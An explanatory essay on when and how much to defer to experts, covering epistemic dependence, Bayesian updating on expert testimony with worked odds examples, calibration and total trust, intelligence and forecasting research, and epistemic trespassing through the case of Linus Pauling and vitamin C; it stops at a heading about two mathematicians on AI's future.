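# How much to defer to smart and competent people

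## What deference is and what makes someone an expert

You defer to an expert when you move your belief toward theirs because they hold it, and not because you have checked the reasons. Patients defer to doctors, juries to forensic chemists, and physicists usually to other physicists. Philosophers study deference within epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief, while psychologists and forecasting researchers measure how often experts turn out to be right. Deciding how much to defer is difficult because capable people with relevant knowledge are right more often than everyone else but are still sometimes wrong, and occasionally all wrong together. It is most difficult where such people disagree widely, as they do about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

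Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a fever and chest pain, and the doctor tells him he has pneumonia. He cannot read the X-ray and doesn't know which other illnesses produce the same signs, but he has good reason to believe her. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how good that reason is in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*. They studied 515 patients admitted from a Swiss hospital's emergency department to its internal medicine wards, and compared each patient's first diagnosis with the one at discharge, or on day 28 if the patient was still in hospital. They judged that the emergency doctors had got the diagnosis wrong, missed it or reached it late in 52 cases (10.1%).

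The figure is a rough estimate. The ward doctors can be mistaken too, the researchers did not count an error when nobody could reasonably have found the real illness at the time, and only 515 of the 3,971 patients admitted in that period entered the study. The doctor's opinion is still strong evidence, but a patient who treated such opinions as certain would be wrong perhaps one time in ten.

### Credence, evidence and peers

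Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. If the man with the chest pain had a credence of 0.3 that he had pneumonia and raised it to 0.85 on hearing the doctor, he deferred to her a good deal, but not completely. In the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), two people disagree whenever their credences in a claim differ, even if both think it is likely.

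The fever and the shadow on the X-ray are first-order evidence, meaning facts and arguments that bear on the question itself. The doctor's belief that it is pneumonia is a fact about who believes what. Ru Ye illustrates the contrast in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* with a detective who has fingerprints and witness statements pointing to John, and who then remembers not having slept for days. The fingerprints are first-order evidence. Philosophers call the lack of sleep higher-order evidence because it has no bearing on whether John killed anyone, but does bear on how far the detective should trust a conclusion drawn from the fingerprints.

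Philosophers disagree about how much higher-order evidence, such as evidence that your own reasoning is impaired, should count. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot who calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers say she should now doubt her answer. Others say she should go on believing what the gauges support, because her altitude isn't evidence about the fuel. Much of the case for deference depends on the first view, because a layperson looking at a page of climate data is in a worse position than the pilot, who at least knows how to do the calculation when her head is clear.

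An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as able as you are to judge a given question. Kelly (2006) took the term from Gary Gutting, who had used it for people alike in intelligence, perspicacity, honesty and thoroughness. Kelly added that peers must also have seen the same evidence and arguments. Peers can differ on these points as long as they are equally likely to answer correctly, as when one person's longer study makes up for another's sharper mind.

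Even that is ambiguous. Suppose two students know that when their homework answers have conflicted, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. When they disagree again, neither has any reason to favour her own answer. Now suppose someone is very confident that the planet is warming and expects a friend to judge the matter equally well. If the friend denies it, the first person will be about 95% confident that the friend has made a mistake. The first person considered the friend a peer before the friend spoke, but not afterwards. By contrast, you think an expert is more likely than you to be right before either of you has said anything.

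### Why nobody can avoid deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He also accepted relativity without being able to read the books that support it, and after struggling with freshman calculus he suspected that no amount of study would enable him to.

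Hardwig concluded that a layperson's belief can be rational so long as he has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. This applies even to a layperson who has not done the relevant inquiry, could not do it, and cannot judge or perhaps even understand the expert's evidence. If his belief were irrational, so would be a very large share of what people believe in any complex society. People would also become less rational as their society discovered more, since each would hold a smaller part of the evidence. Hardwig thought this absurd. A person who refused to rely on anybody would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking other doctors about your doctor is sensible, but you are still relying on doctors, just more of them.

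Experts also rely on work they have not checked themselves. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and the group that analysed roughly a third of the data spent another 60. The work yielded 47 recorded events. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimentalists could not have made any changes to the theory that the result called for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. He granted that particle physics is an extreme case, but a scientist who cites an earlier result without repeating the work also relies on others, on a smaller scale.

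One part of the argument has worn less well. Hardwig held that the layperson's reasons, though good, are not evidence for the claim, because the case for it gets no stronger when somebody learns that an expert has made it. That is true of the case in the expert's files. The layperson's own information has changed, however, and Alex Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, an encyclopedia entry, replies that a reliable person's statement is itself evidence for what she states. This seems right, and it makes deference less peculiar than Hardwig thought. The patient who believes his doctor is following the best evidence he has. (Whether her opinion should also push his other evidence aside is a separate dispute.)

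Hardwig later described trust in experts as at least partly blind. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman objected that listeners often have their own reasons for trusting one speaker over another. If someone on the street tells you a sophisticated mathematical proposition, you have much more reason to believe it if you recognise the speaker as a mathematics professor than if the speaker is a nine-year-old child, even if you cannot assess the proposition yourself.

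### Status and reliability

The professor's position is a reason to believe him only if people in such positions tend to be right. Worsnip therefore distinguishes two conceptions of an expert. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority on the subject. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone whose public statements on the subject have a record of being right.

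Goldman draws much the same line between reputational and objective expertise, and says more about what the objective kind requires. An expert must hold far more true beliefs about the subject, or far fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, so someone who only avoids a few popular errors in a badly misinformed community does not qualify. And she must be skilled at applying those beliefs to new questions. Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, agrees that experts need true beliefs but thinks these are not enough, since a layperson can acquire a great many by reading. She thinks an expert must also have deep understanding and be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word, as a pathologist must be able to examine tissue for herself.

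If "expert" means a person with status, the advice to defer to experts is easy to follow but can mislead. Institutions sometimes promote misinformed people, and people with status may shade their views toward their politics or toward whatever wins grants, and some may lie. If "expert" means a reliable person, the advice is sound but very hard to follow. To check whether someone's past statements were true, you need an independent way of knowing the truth, and if you have that, you are close to being an expert yourself and have less need to defer.

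Worsnip tentatively suggests treating a person as an expert whenever she has the status of an expert and we lack strong positive reasons to think her unreliable. This compromise is a sensible default, but it works better in some fields than in others. An emergency doctor's mistakes often come to light within days, when a colleague upstairs changes the diagnosis, so a hospital has some chance of learning which of its doctors to trust. Where it takes decades to learn whether a statement was true, a person can keep the status without being reliable, and outsiders will lack reasons to doubt her because nobody has been able to gather any. It seems best, then, to use "expert" for someone with far more knowledge and skill on a subject than most people, whose answers on it are therefore more often right, and to treat degrees and posts as evidence that a person is an expert.

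### What "smart and competent" runs together

When people call somebody smart and competent, they may mean any of four qualities, which do not always come together. One is general intelligence, the ability to learn quickly and reason well about unfamiliar things. It makes expertise easier to acquire but does not supply the facts. A brilliant mathematician with no medical training, for example, does not know which illnesses can be mistaken for pneumonia.

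Knowing a field includes knowing those facts, the existing evidence, and what others in the field make of that evidence. Goldman also points out that a scholar may know every study and every rival's opinion and still be largely wrong on the main questions. He would call such a person an expert only in a weak sense.

Good judgement under uncertainty is the skill of reaching a sensible degree of confidence when the evidence is inconclusive. Research on medical errors suggests that this skill is distinct from knowledge. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* reports that about 75% of diagnostic failures appear to have a cognitive origin, and that several studies found that gaps in doctors' conceptual knowledge were not a significant source of error. The two are probably not so separate, though, since Ackfeld and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims that groups inadequate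 knowledge with poor skills and reasoning as common causes. Part of good judgement is knowing when you are on weak ground. The Swiss doctors rated the difficulty of each diagnosis, and each extra point on a five-point scale went with 42% higher odds that the diagnosis would later count as wrong or missed. This suggests that a doctor's own doubts are worth hearing, although the link disappeared when the researchers analysed the ratings more simply.

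Honesty in reporting also belongs on the list, because patients hear those doubts only if the doctor voices them. Suppose a surgeon privately gives an operation a 0.6 chance of success but tells her patient that it will go fine. Even if her knowledge and judgement are excellent, his credence will end up much too high. Hardwig lists other reasons an expert may say something untrue: she may have a stake in the outcome, refuse to admit a mistake, cover for her peers or give in to pressure from them. He adds that such failings matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test her arguments for themselves.

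### Why expertise helps, and how it can fail

Much of an expert's advantage is information. The ward doctors in the Swiss study need not have been cleverer than the emergency doctors whose diagnoses they revised. They had days rather than hours, so they could phone the family doctor, wait for slow tests and see whether the patient improved. Training adds the skill to use information. Goldman's expert knows which parts of her knowledge apply to a new question and how to use them, while a layperson looking at the same X-ray as a doctor sees grey smudges.

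Colleagues also catch errors. In the Swiss study, patients whom a specialist had seen in the emergency department had about 70% lower odds of a diagnosis that later proved wrong or missed. This is weak evidence that a second expert helps. Supervisors decided which patients needed a specialist, sometimes because the problem was already clear, and ward doctors may be slower to overrule a specialist. Even experts who disagree usually share an advantage over outsiders. In Fileva's example, physicians may differ on hormone treatment for a thyroid condition, but none of them would send the patient to an astrologer.

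Experts can be wrong without being foolish. The emergency doctor may lack the one test that would change her mind. A whole profession may share an assumption that no colleague thinks to question. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and Fileva argues that this verdict was never simply a medical one. Since psychiatrists broadly agreed on the values behind it, their agreement was little use as a check. Money and career prospects can also bias many experts in the same direction without anyone lying. Some questions can't yet be answered, because the decisive evidence doesn't exist or no known method can uncover it. Hardwig claimed that experts are less likely to be mistaken only where sustained inquiry is an effective way of finding the answer. Elsewhere, someone who has studied a question for thirty years will know far more about it than a newcomer, but may be hardly more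 likely to get it right.

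## How far one expert's opinion should move you

When his doctor said "pneumonia", the man with the chest pain raised his credence that he had it from 0.3 to 0.85. Whether that was too much depends on how probable pneumonia was before she spoke, and on how much more often doctors say "pneumonia" to patients who have it than to similar patients who don't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence given new evidence, combines the two and is easiest to use with odds.

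### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.5 is the same as odds of 1 to 1, 0.75 is 3 to 1, and 0.01 is 1 to 99. To get back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both, so that 3 to 1 becomes 3/4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

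new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert judges claims correctly 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. She says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so her yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If you thought a claim was 50% likely, her yes turns odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, and your credence should rise to 90%. If you thought it was only 1% likely, her yes turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, and your credence should rise to about 8%.

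Many people find the 8% hard to accept, but counting cases helps. Take 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true. The expert says yes to 9 of the true ones and, by mistake, to 99 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of her 108 yeses, about 8%, are right. She is as good at judging improbable claims as probable ones, but far more of the improbable claims are false, so more of her yeses are mistakes.

The table shows what your credence should be after a yes from experts of different accuracy.

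| Your credence before | Expert right 70% of the time | Expert right 90% of the time | Expert right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |

You can also run the calculation backwards. When the patient went from 0.3 to 0.85, he multiplied his odds of having pneumonia by about 13. In effect, he assumed that doctors say "pneumonia" about 13 times as often to people who have it as to similar people who don't. He may not know whether that is true, but it is at least a specific question.

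"Right 90% of the time" can also mean that 90% of an expert's diagnoses turn out to be correct. The Swiss figure for emergency doctors is of this kind, so a typical patient should end up roughly 90% confident in his diagnosis. If he put that figure into the formula as the doctor's accuracy and then multiplied by a low prior for his illness, he would count the illness's rarity twice. A high score can also be worthless as evidence. Someone who always says that patients don't have a disease that affects one person in a hundred will be right 99% of the time, but her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's credence.

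### Why you can believe a surprising report

Suppose a newspaper gets 99% of its facts right and prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability that this number would win was one in a million. If you gave the report a likelihood ratio of 99, as in the last column of the table, you would have to conclude that the paper was almost certainly wrong, and so was every lottery result ever printed.

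The mistake is in the likelihood ratio. If another ticket won, the paper would print this number only if it made an error, which has a probability of 1%, and the error produced this number out of the 999,999 wrong ones. If all wrong numbers are equally likely, the probability of this is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, the new odds are 99 to 1, and you should be about 99% sure. The number's low prior probability doesn't make the report less reliable, because an error was just as unlikely to produce that number.

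Two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace compared the two kinds of case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. A witness who lies one time in ten watches somebody draw from an urn. If the urn holds the numbers 1 to 1,000 and he announces number 79, the probability that it was 79 is 9/10. If the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one and he announces white, the probability that it was white is 9/1008, less than 1%. The witness and the prior odds are the same in both cases, but he can lie about the number in 999 ways and about the color in only one.

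The witness might also have a reason to prefer a particular lie. Laplace supposed that he had a large stake on number 79, so that when he lied he would name it one time in nine. The probability that 79 came up then falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. Similarly, if a stranger calls to tell you that you have won the lottery, the prior probability is still one in a million, but people who make such calls falsely all say that you won, so the call is probably false. Honest mistakes have the same effect when they tend to go one way.

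When an expert tells you something surprising, how far it should move you depends on how likely she would have been to say exactly this if she were wrong. A historian's date for a treaty and a chemist's figure for a boiling point are like the lottery report, because either expert could have made many different mistakes and few of them would have produced this particular answer. A radiologist who sees a tumour on a healthy person's routine scan is more like the witness who announces a white ball, and so is a laboratory that reports a particle moving faster than light. Most diagnoses fall somewhere between. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses pneumonia has confused it with one of the few other illnesses that cause fever and chest pain, so her diagnosis is better evidence than a simple yes but much weaker than a printed lottery number.

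The number of possible answers also affects how accurate an expert must be to be useful. Laplace noted that with only two numbers in the urn, a witness who is right four times in ten makes the number he names less probable. With three numbers, any witness who is right more than a third of the time makes it more probable. A doctor choosing among ten illnesses can therefore be wrong more often than right and still give evidence for the one she names.

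### When the expert states a probability

Forecasters and many doctors give a probability instead of a yes or no. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines that you open a weather app and unexpectedly read that there is a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. To apply Bayes' theorem in full, you would need a prior for the hurricane. You would also need to know how likely the app was to show exactly 30% if a hurricane were coming, and if it were not. Hardly anyone has opinions about that. Most people who trusted the app would just come to believe that the chance was 30%.

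Philosophers have turned this response into a rule. Haim Gaifman (1988) defined an expert, from the point of view of a particular listener, as somebody whose probability the listener would adopt merely on learning it. James Joyce (2007) and Adam Elga used the same idea. In the example that opens Elga (2007), *Reflection and Disagreement*, his probability for rain, given that the local forecaster's is 60%, is also 60%. In symbols:

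P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

Here H is any claim within the expert's subject and P is your own credence. The definition describes how you treat a person once you have decided to rely on her completely, so, as Roussos remarks, it doesn't help you find out who the experts are.

Adopting whatever number the forecaster gives doesn't entirely discard your prior, because your credence before she speaks must equal the average of the numbers she might give, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you think she is equally likely to say 60% or 20%, you should already be at 40%. Someone who defers to the app in this way and is almost sure that no hurricane will come must therefore think it very unlikely that the app will show 30%. If it does, they have reason to worry about Thursday and some reason to suspect a fault in the app.

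Adopting the forecaster's number is often better than multiplying it by your own prior. A competent forecaster already knows how rarely hurricanes reach London and has allowed for that in the 30%. If you lowered the figure for the same reason, you would make the same error as the patient who counts the rarity of his illness twice. Your sense that something is improbable may also rest on very little, and Roussos asks what the reader of the app knows about hurricanes.

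The rule is exactly right only when the expert is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the claims she gives a 30% probability turn out to be true. Real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but Roussos still defends the rule, arguing that we usually don't know in which direction an expert errs and can still expect to do better with her number than with our own. That is a good reason for a layperson with no other information, but it no longer applies once you know, for instance, that a forecaster tends to be overconfident.

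Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. He would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident it would snow, but if she were confident it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. You also can't be certain that you are good at picking advisers. In practice, people adopt an expert's estimate if it falls within a range they consider sane, and begin to doubt the expert if it falls outside that range.

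### Evidence the expert lacks

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) distinguishes database experts, who have more information than you, from analyst experts, who are better at judging what information implies. Many experts are both. Elga gives examples of people who have one advantage without the other. One forecaster has plenty of data but is very drunk, so she is no longer an analyst expert. Another is sober and skilled but does not know that you have been seeding the clouds to make it rain.

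Suppose the sober forecaster gives rain 5%. You should not adopt that figure, since she would not hold it herself if she knew about the clouds. Elga's advice is to adopt the credence she would have if she had your extra information:

P(H | the expert's credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is everything relevant that you know and she doesn't. When X is empty, this means adopting her credence.

The patient may also know something his doctor doesn't. Say she gives pneumonia a probability of 0.85, which is odds of 17 to 3, and he then remembers that one of his calves has been swollen since a long flight. That suggests a blood clot, which can travel to the lung and cause similar symptoms. If the swelling is four times as probable without pneumonia as with it, the odds drop to 17 to 12 and his credence should be 59%. But the doctor should be the one to estimate that ratio, because she knows better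 than he does what a swollen calf signifies. So he should tell her about the calf and listen to what she says next. If he were relying on a medical book, he would have to guess what its author would have said about a case like his.

### Trusting an expert without copying her

Adopting an expert's credences also runs into a logical problem when she has doubts about herself. Suppose you want to adopt all the credences of whoever in the hospital is the best judge of your case. That is Dr Adams, but she is only 70% sure of it. If you suppose that she is the best judge, you must be certain of it under that supposition, but copying her credences would make you only 70% sure. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that the usual rule of adopting the expert's credences therefore prevents you from deferring to anyone you think might be unsure that they are the expert.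 They also reject a popular repair, which is to adopt the credences the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert, because you could satisfy that rule while knowing that her actual credences always favoured the wrong answer.

They suggest starting from decisions instead. You defer to an expert if, for any choice you might face, you would sooner have it made with her probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call total trust:

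E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

One principle for deferring to an expert applies to any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres. If all you learn is that her estimate is at least some number t, yours should be at least t, and if all you learn is that hers is at most t, yours should be at most t. For a single claim, this means that if all you learn is that she is at least 75% confident, you should be at least 75% confident too.

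*Local Trust*, a post explaining the paper, has an example that shows how this differs from copying. The forecaster, Alice, gives only four forecasts for rain: 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%. Spread over 60 days, the probabilities in the example come to this:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so without a forecast your credence is 40%. On the 24 days when Alice says 75% or more, it rains 18 times, or 75% of the time. Her forecasts also hold up at the other thresholds, so you totally trust her about rain. But on the 20 days when she says exactly 75%, it rains only 14 times, so you should correct for her slight overconfidence and believe 70%.

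Alice's judgement is better than yours, but you would do better still by hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself. Suppose that each day you can pay £73 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains. Going by your own 40%, you would never buy one, and you would break even. If Alice decided for you, she would buy on all 24 days when she put the chance of rain at 75% or more, win on 18 of them, and leave you £48 ahead. If you heard her forecast and then decided for yourself, you would buy only on the four days when she was certain of rain, and make £108.

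Dorst and colleagues also show that you totally trust an expert about some quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure counts as reasonable if nobody can expect to score better by giving an estimate other than their real one. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a more direct proof for the case where you trust the expert about everything.

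It matters that the principle covers quantities as well as single claims. In one of the paper's examples, your credences in three possible outcomes are 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert passes the test for every single claim, even if you suppose that some other claim is true. Then somebody offers a bet that pays 29 on the first outcome and loses 3 on the second and 13 on the third. The expert will want to take it whatever she turns out to think, but by your own credences it loses 0.26 on average. You would be right not to let her place that bet for you, even though there is no single claim on which you distrust her.

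Total trust is a more realistic standard than copying because it allows for experts who doubt themselves and experts whose numbers need a small correction. It can also apply to one subject at a time, so you can trust Alice about rain without trusting her about share prices. It is still demanding, because the inequality has to hold at every threshold, and few people would become 99% sure of a shower of eggplants on learning that their forecaster was. For most real experts, the principle holds over the range of things they might sensibly say, and a listener needs some idea of where that range ends.

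### When your own view adds something

In Alice's case, you added something because you knew her habits as a forecaster. You may also know something about the question itself. Suppose you and an expert both started at 50% on some claim, and you have since moved to 60% on your evidence and she has moved to 80% on hers. What your credence should be now depends on where each of you got your evidence.

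If your evidence and the expert's are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, what you found gives no further hint about what she found, you can multiply the likelihood ratios. Your evidence moved you from even odds to 3 to 2, a ratio of 1.5. Hers moved her from even odds to 4 to 1, a ratio of 4. Together they give odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%. This is higher than either of your credences because each of you found a separate reason to believe the claim. Averaging your credences would give 70% and discard most of your combined evidence.

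If you both read the same documents and she judges such documents better than you do, your estimate should be her 80%, because your 60% is a less skilful reading of evidence she has already counted. Philosophers disagree about whether your own reading should keep some weight even then. Often your evidence only partly overlaps with hers. If the part she hadn't seen had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, you would end at about 83%.

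How far an expert's opinion should move you also depends on where you both started. If you shared a prior and then saw independent evidence, the combined odds are your odds times hers, divided by the prior odds. For example, you might now be at 60% and she might be at 80%. If you both started at 20%, you each found strong evidence for the claim, and the combined probability is 96%. If you both started at 70%, your evidence counted against the claim, and the combined probability is 72%, which is lower than hers.

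Laypeople should probably be slow to use the larger figures. They sometimes have evidence an expert lacks, as when a patient knows things about his own body that his doctor doesn't. But someone who has read some articles about vaccines has rarely found anything an immunologist hasn't seen many times. If you treat that reading as independent evidence, you will become too confident when you agree with the expert and stay too far from her view when you disagree. You can usually find out whether your point is new to her by asking. Shared evidence is a larger problem when several experts agree.

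### Estimating the likelihoods

Peter Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed treating an expert's stated probability as data. You ask how likely the expert would be to state that number if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. You can then correct for an overconfident expert as you would for a thermometer that reads two degrees high. Even a number you would never adopt as your own can be informative. If a nervous colleague says "90% chance of disaster" before every failed launch and half of all successful ones, her warning has a likelihood ratio of 2.

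Roussos objects that to be ready for anything, you would need a view about every number that any expert might give on any claim, including claims you have never heard of. A defender of Bayes' theorem can reply that nobody has to do this in advance or in full, just as nobody has to do trigonometry to catch a ball. Roussos accepts this reply as an account of what a rational person's beliefs should look like, but he wants advice that a policymaker can follow, and for that purpose his objection is strong.

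A listener also has to consider whether the expert is reporting what she really thinks. According to Valsecchi's survey *Learning from Experts* (2018), Bayesian writers generally assume that she is, whereas economists who use game theory ask what an expert with interests of her own would choose to say. In a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), the expert knows the exact answer but wants the listener to act differently than he would if he knew it too. She can never convey the answer exactly, so at best he learns which of a limited number of ranges it falls in, and the ranges become less informative as his interests and hers diverge. For example, a buyer who hears a salesman call a product excellent may learn little more than that it isn't terrible.

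When you have little evidence for estimating a likelihood ratio, it helps to try several values. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an expert who you think is right between 80% and 95% of the time says it is true. Your estimate should rise to 31% if the expert's accuracy is 80%, and to 68% if it is 95%. Uncertainty about your own starting point matters much less here. If the expert is right 90% of the time, starting at 8% takes you to 44%, and starting at 12% takes you to 55%. In a case like this, working out how reliable the expert is on this kind of question helps more than refining your own first guess.

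## Checking that the expertise covers the question

The best way to judge an expert's reliability would be to check how often she has been right about similar questions. Nobody has compiled that record for most experts, so people judge by what they can see, and they often notice first that someone is very clever.

### What intelligence is worth

Cleverness does help. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied a tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics over two years. They also took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. Those with higher test scores tended to forecast better, with a correlation of about 0.23. If both scores follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen volunteers would be the better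 forecaster about 57% of the time.

How often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of about 0.49. That is enough to pick the better of two forecasters 66% of the time, although frequent revisers also gained from using later news. The volunteers were brighter than the general public, and a test predicts less within a group whose members are all fairly good at it, so intelligence probably matters more across the whole population. But someone choosing between two professors or two doctors is also choosing within a bright group, so the low figure for intelligence is about right for that choice.

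Intelligent people seem no better than others at noticing their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several well-known reasoning errors to 482 undergraduates, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The students rated how likely they and the average student at their university were to make each error. Most thought themselves less prone to the errors than others, and the gap was no smaller, and if anything slightly larger, among students with higher SAT scores. Some of these students may have been right, since able people do avoid some of these errors more often. But students without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. A brilliant person's assurance that she has allowed for her own biases is therefore weak evidence that she has.

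Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues reported a more alarming result in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse overall, since 25% of them got worse, compared with 16% of the others. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 could wrongly conclude that the cream works. As you would expect, numerate people read the table correctly more often.

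Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and this time politics affected the answers. The least numerate people were 25 percentage points likelier to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and the most numerate were 45 points likelier. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners check the arithmetic selectively, when they dislike the first answer they reach.

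Later studies have not supported the part about numeracy. Elizabeth Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, again found that people reasoned in favour of their own politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, also failed to confirm the effect. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link either, in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. So being good with numbers probably doesn't make people more partisan, but these studies give no reason to think it makes them less so.

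Seniority can also mislead. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as earning a little per hundred presses or earning money for a charity. They then asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these incentives. As a group, the academics were more accurate than non-experts such as students and online workers. Among the academics, though, accuracy was unrelated to rank, citations, field or experience of similar experiments.

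Academic standing helped to identify a group worth asking, but not the best forecasters within it. This was one unusual task, and seniority may count for more where people get frequent feedback on their judgements. Still, the most eminent member of a profession isn't necessarily the best one to ask.

### Epistemic trespassing

Knowledge of one subject often fails to carry over to another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls experts who pass judgement on questions outside their field trespassers. A trespasser may lack the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. For example, a historian who writes about genetics may not have read the studies, and a physicist who has read every study of a new drug may not know how the choice of patients can distort a trial.

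Ballantyne thinks experts may sometimes answer questions outside their own field. Many important questions are what he calls hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence and skills from more than one field. Deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic, for example, involves virology, education and economics. Nobody is an expert in all three, so anyone who gives an overall answer trespasses on other fields to some extent.

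Ballantyne considers how experts who judge questions outside their field might defend doing so. They might say that the other field has no relevant evidence they lack, that such evidence would not change their answer, or that their skills transfer to the new field. Any of these can be true, and a statistician's skills, for instance, do transfer to many subjects. But a person usually needs to know the other field quite well to tell whether the defence holds, and people who know little about a subject are poor judges of how much they are missing. He recommends that experts hold opinions outside their field less confidently, ask more questions, and work with people who have the missing knowledge.

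A listener can apply the same test by asking what evidence and skills the question requires, and whether the expert has them or has worked closely with someone who does.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

One of Ballantyne's examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond. In a bestselling 1970 book, he told readers that large daily doses of vitamin C would protect them from colds. He relied heavily on a trial at a Swiss ski school, in which children who took a gram a day caught 45% fewer colds than those who took a placebo.

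In *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*, Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker (2013) later pooled the trials. In trials with 10,708 people from the general population, those who took vitamin C regularly were only 3% less likely to catch a cold. Their colds were 8% shorter, or about half a day less for a week-long cold. But in five small trials with marathon runners, skiers and soldiers training in severe cold, vitamin C roughly halved the risk of catching a cold. So the Swiss result, from children who were skiing, was probably real, but Pauling wrongly assumed it would apply to everybody.

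Pauling made a similar mistake about cancer. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer* (1976) that 100 terminally ill patients given vitamin C had lived, on average, more than four times as long as 1,000 earlier patients who had not received it. They had picked the comparison group from old hospital records instead of assigning patients to the two groups at random, and critics pointed out that doctors might have declared the comparison patients untreatable at a later stage of their illness.

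Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran two trials that randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo. Edward Creagan and colleagues (1979) found no benefit among 123 patients. Pauling objected that most of them had already had chemotherapy, which might have weakened their immune systems. So Charles Moertel and colleagues (1985) tested 100 patients who had not had chemotherapy, and again found no benefit. Pauling rejected that trial too, partly because the doctors had stopped the vitamin when a patient's tumour grew. He could have objected more strongly that Cameron, unlike the Mayo doctors, had given his patients vitamin C by injection before switching them to tablets. Injections produce much higher concentrations in the blood, and researchers are still testing them.

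Pauling knew a great deal about molecules, including vitamin C, but he had no special advantage in designing and interpreting clinical trials, which was the skill he needed to judge whether it prevented illness. Suppose that in 1970 you thought there was a 10% chance that vitamin C prevented most colds. His endorsement would have raised that to 50% if you treated him as right nine times in ten, but only to 14% if you treated him as a clever man outside his field who was one and a half times as likely to endorse the claim if it was true as if it was false.

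### Two mathematicians on the future of AI

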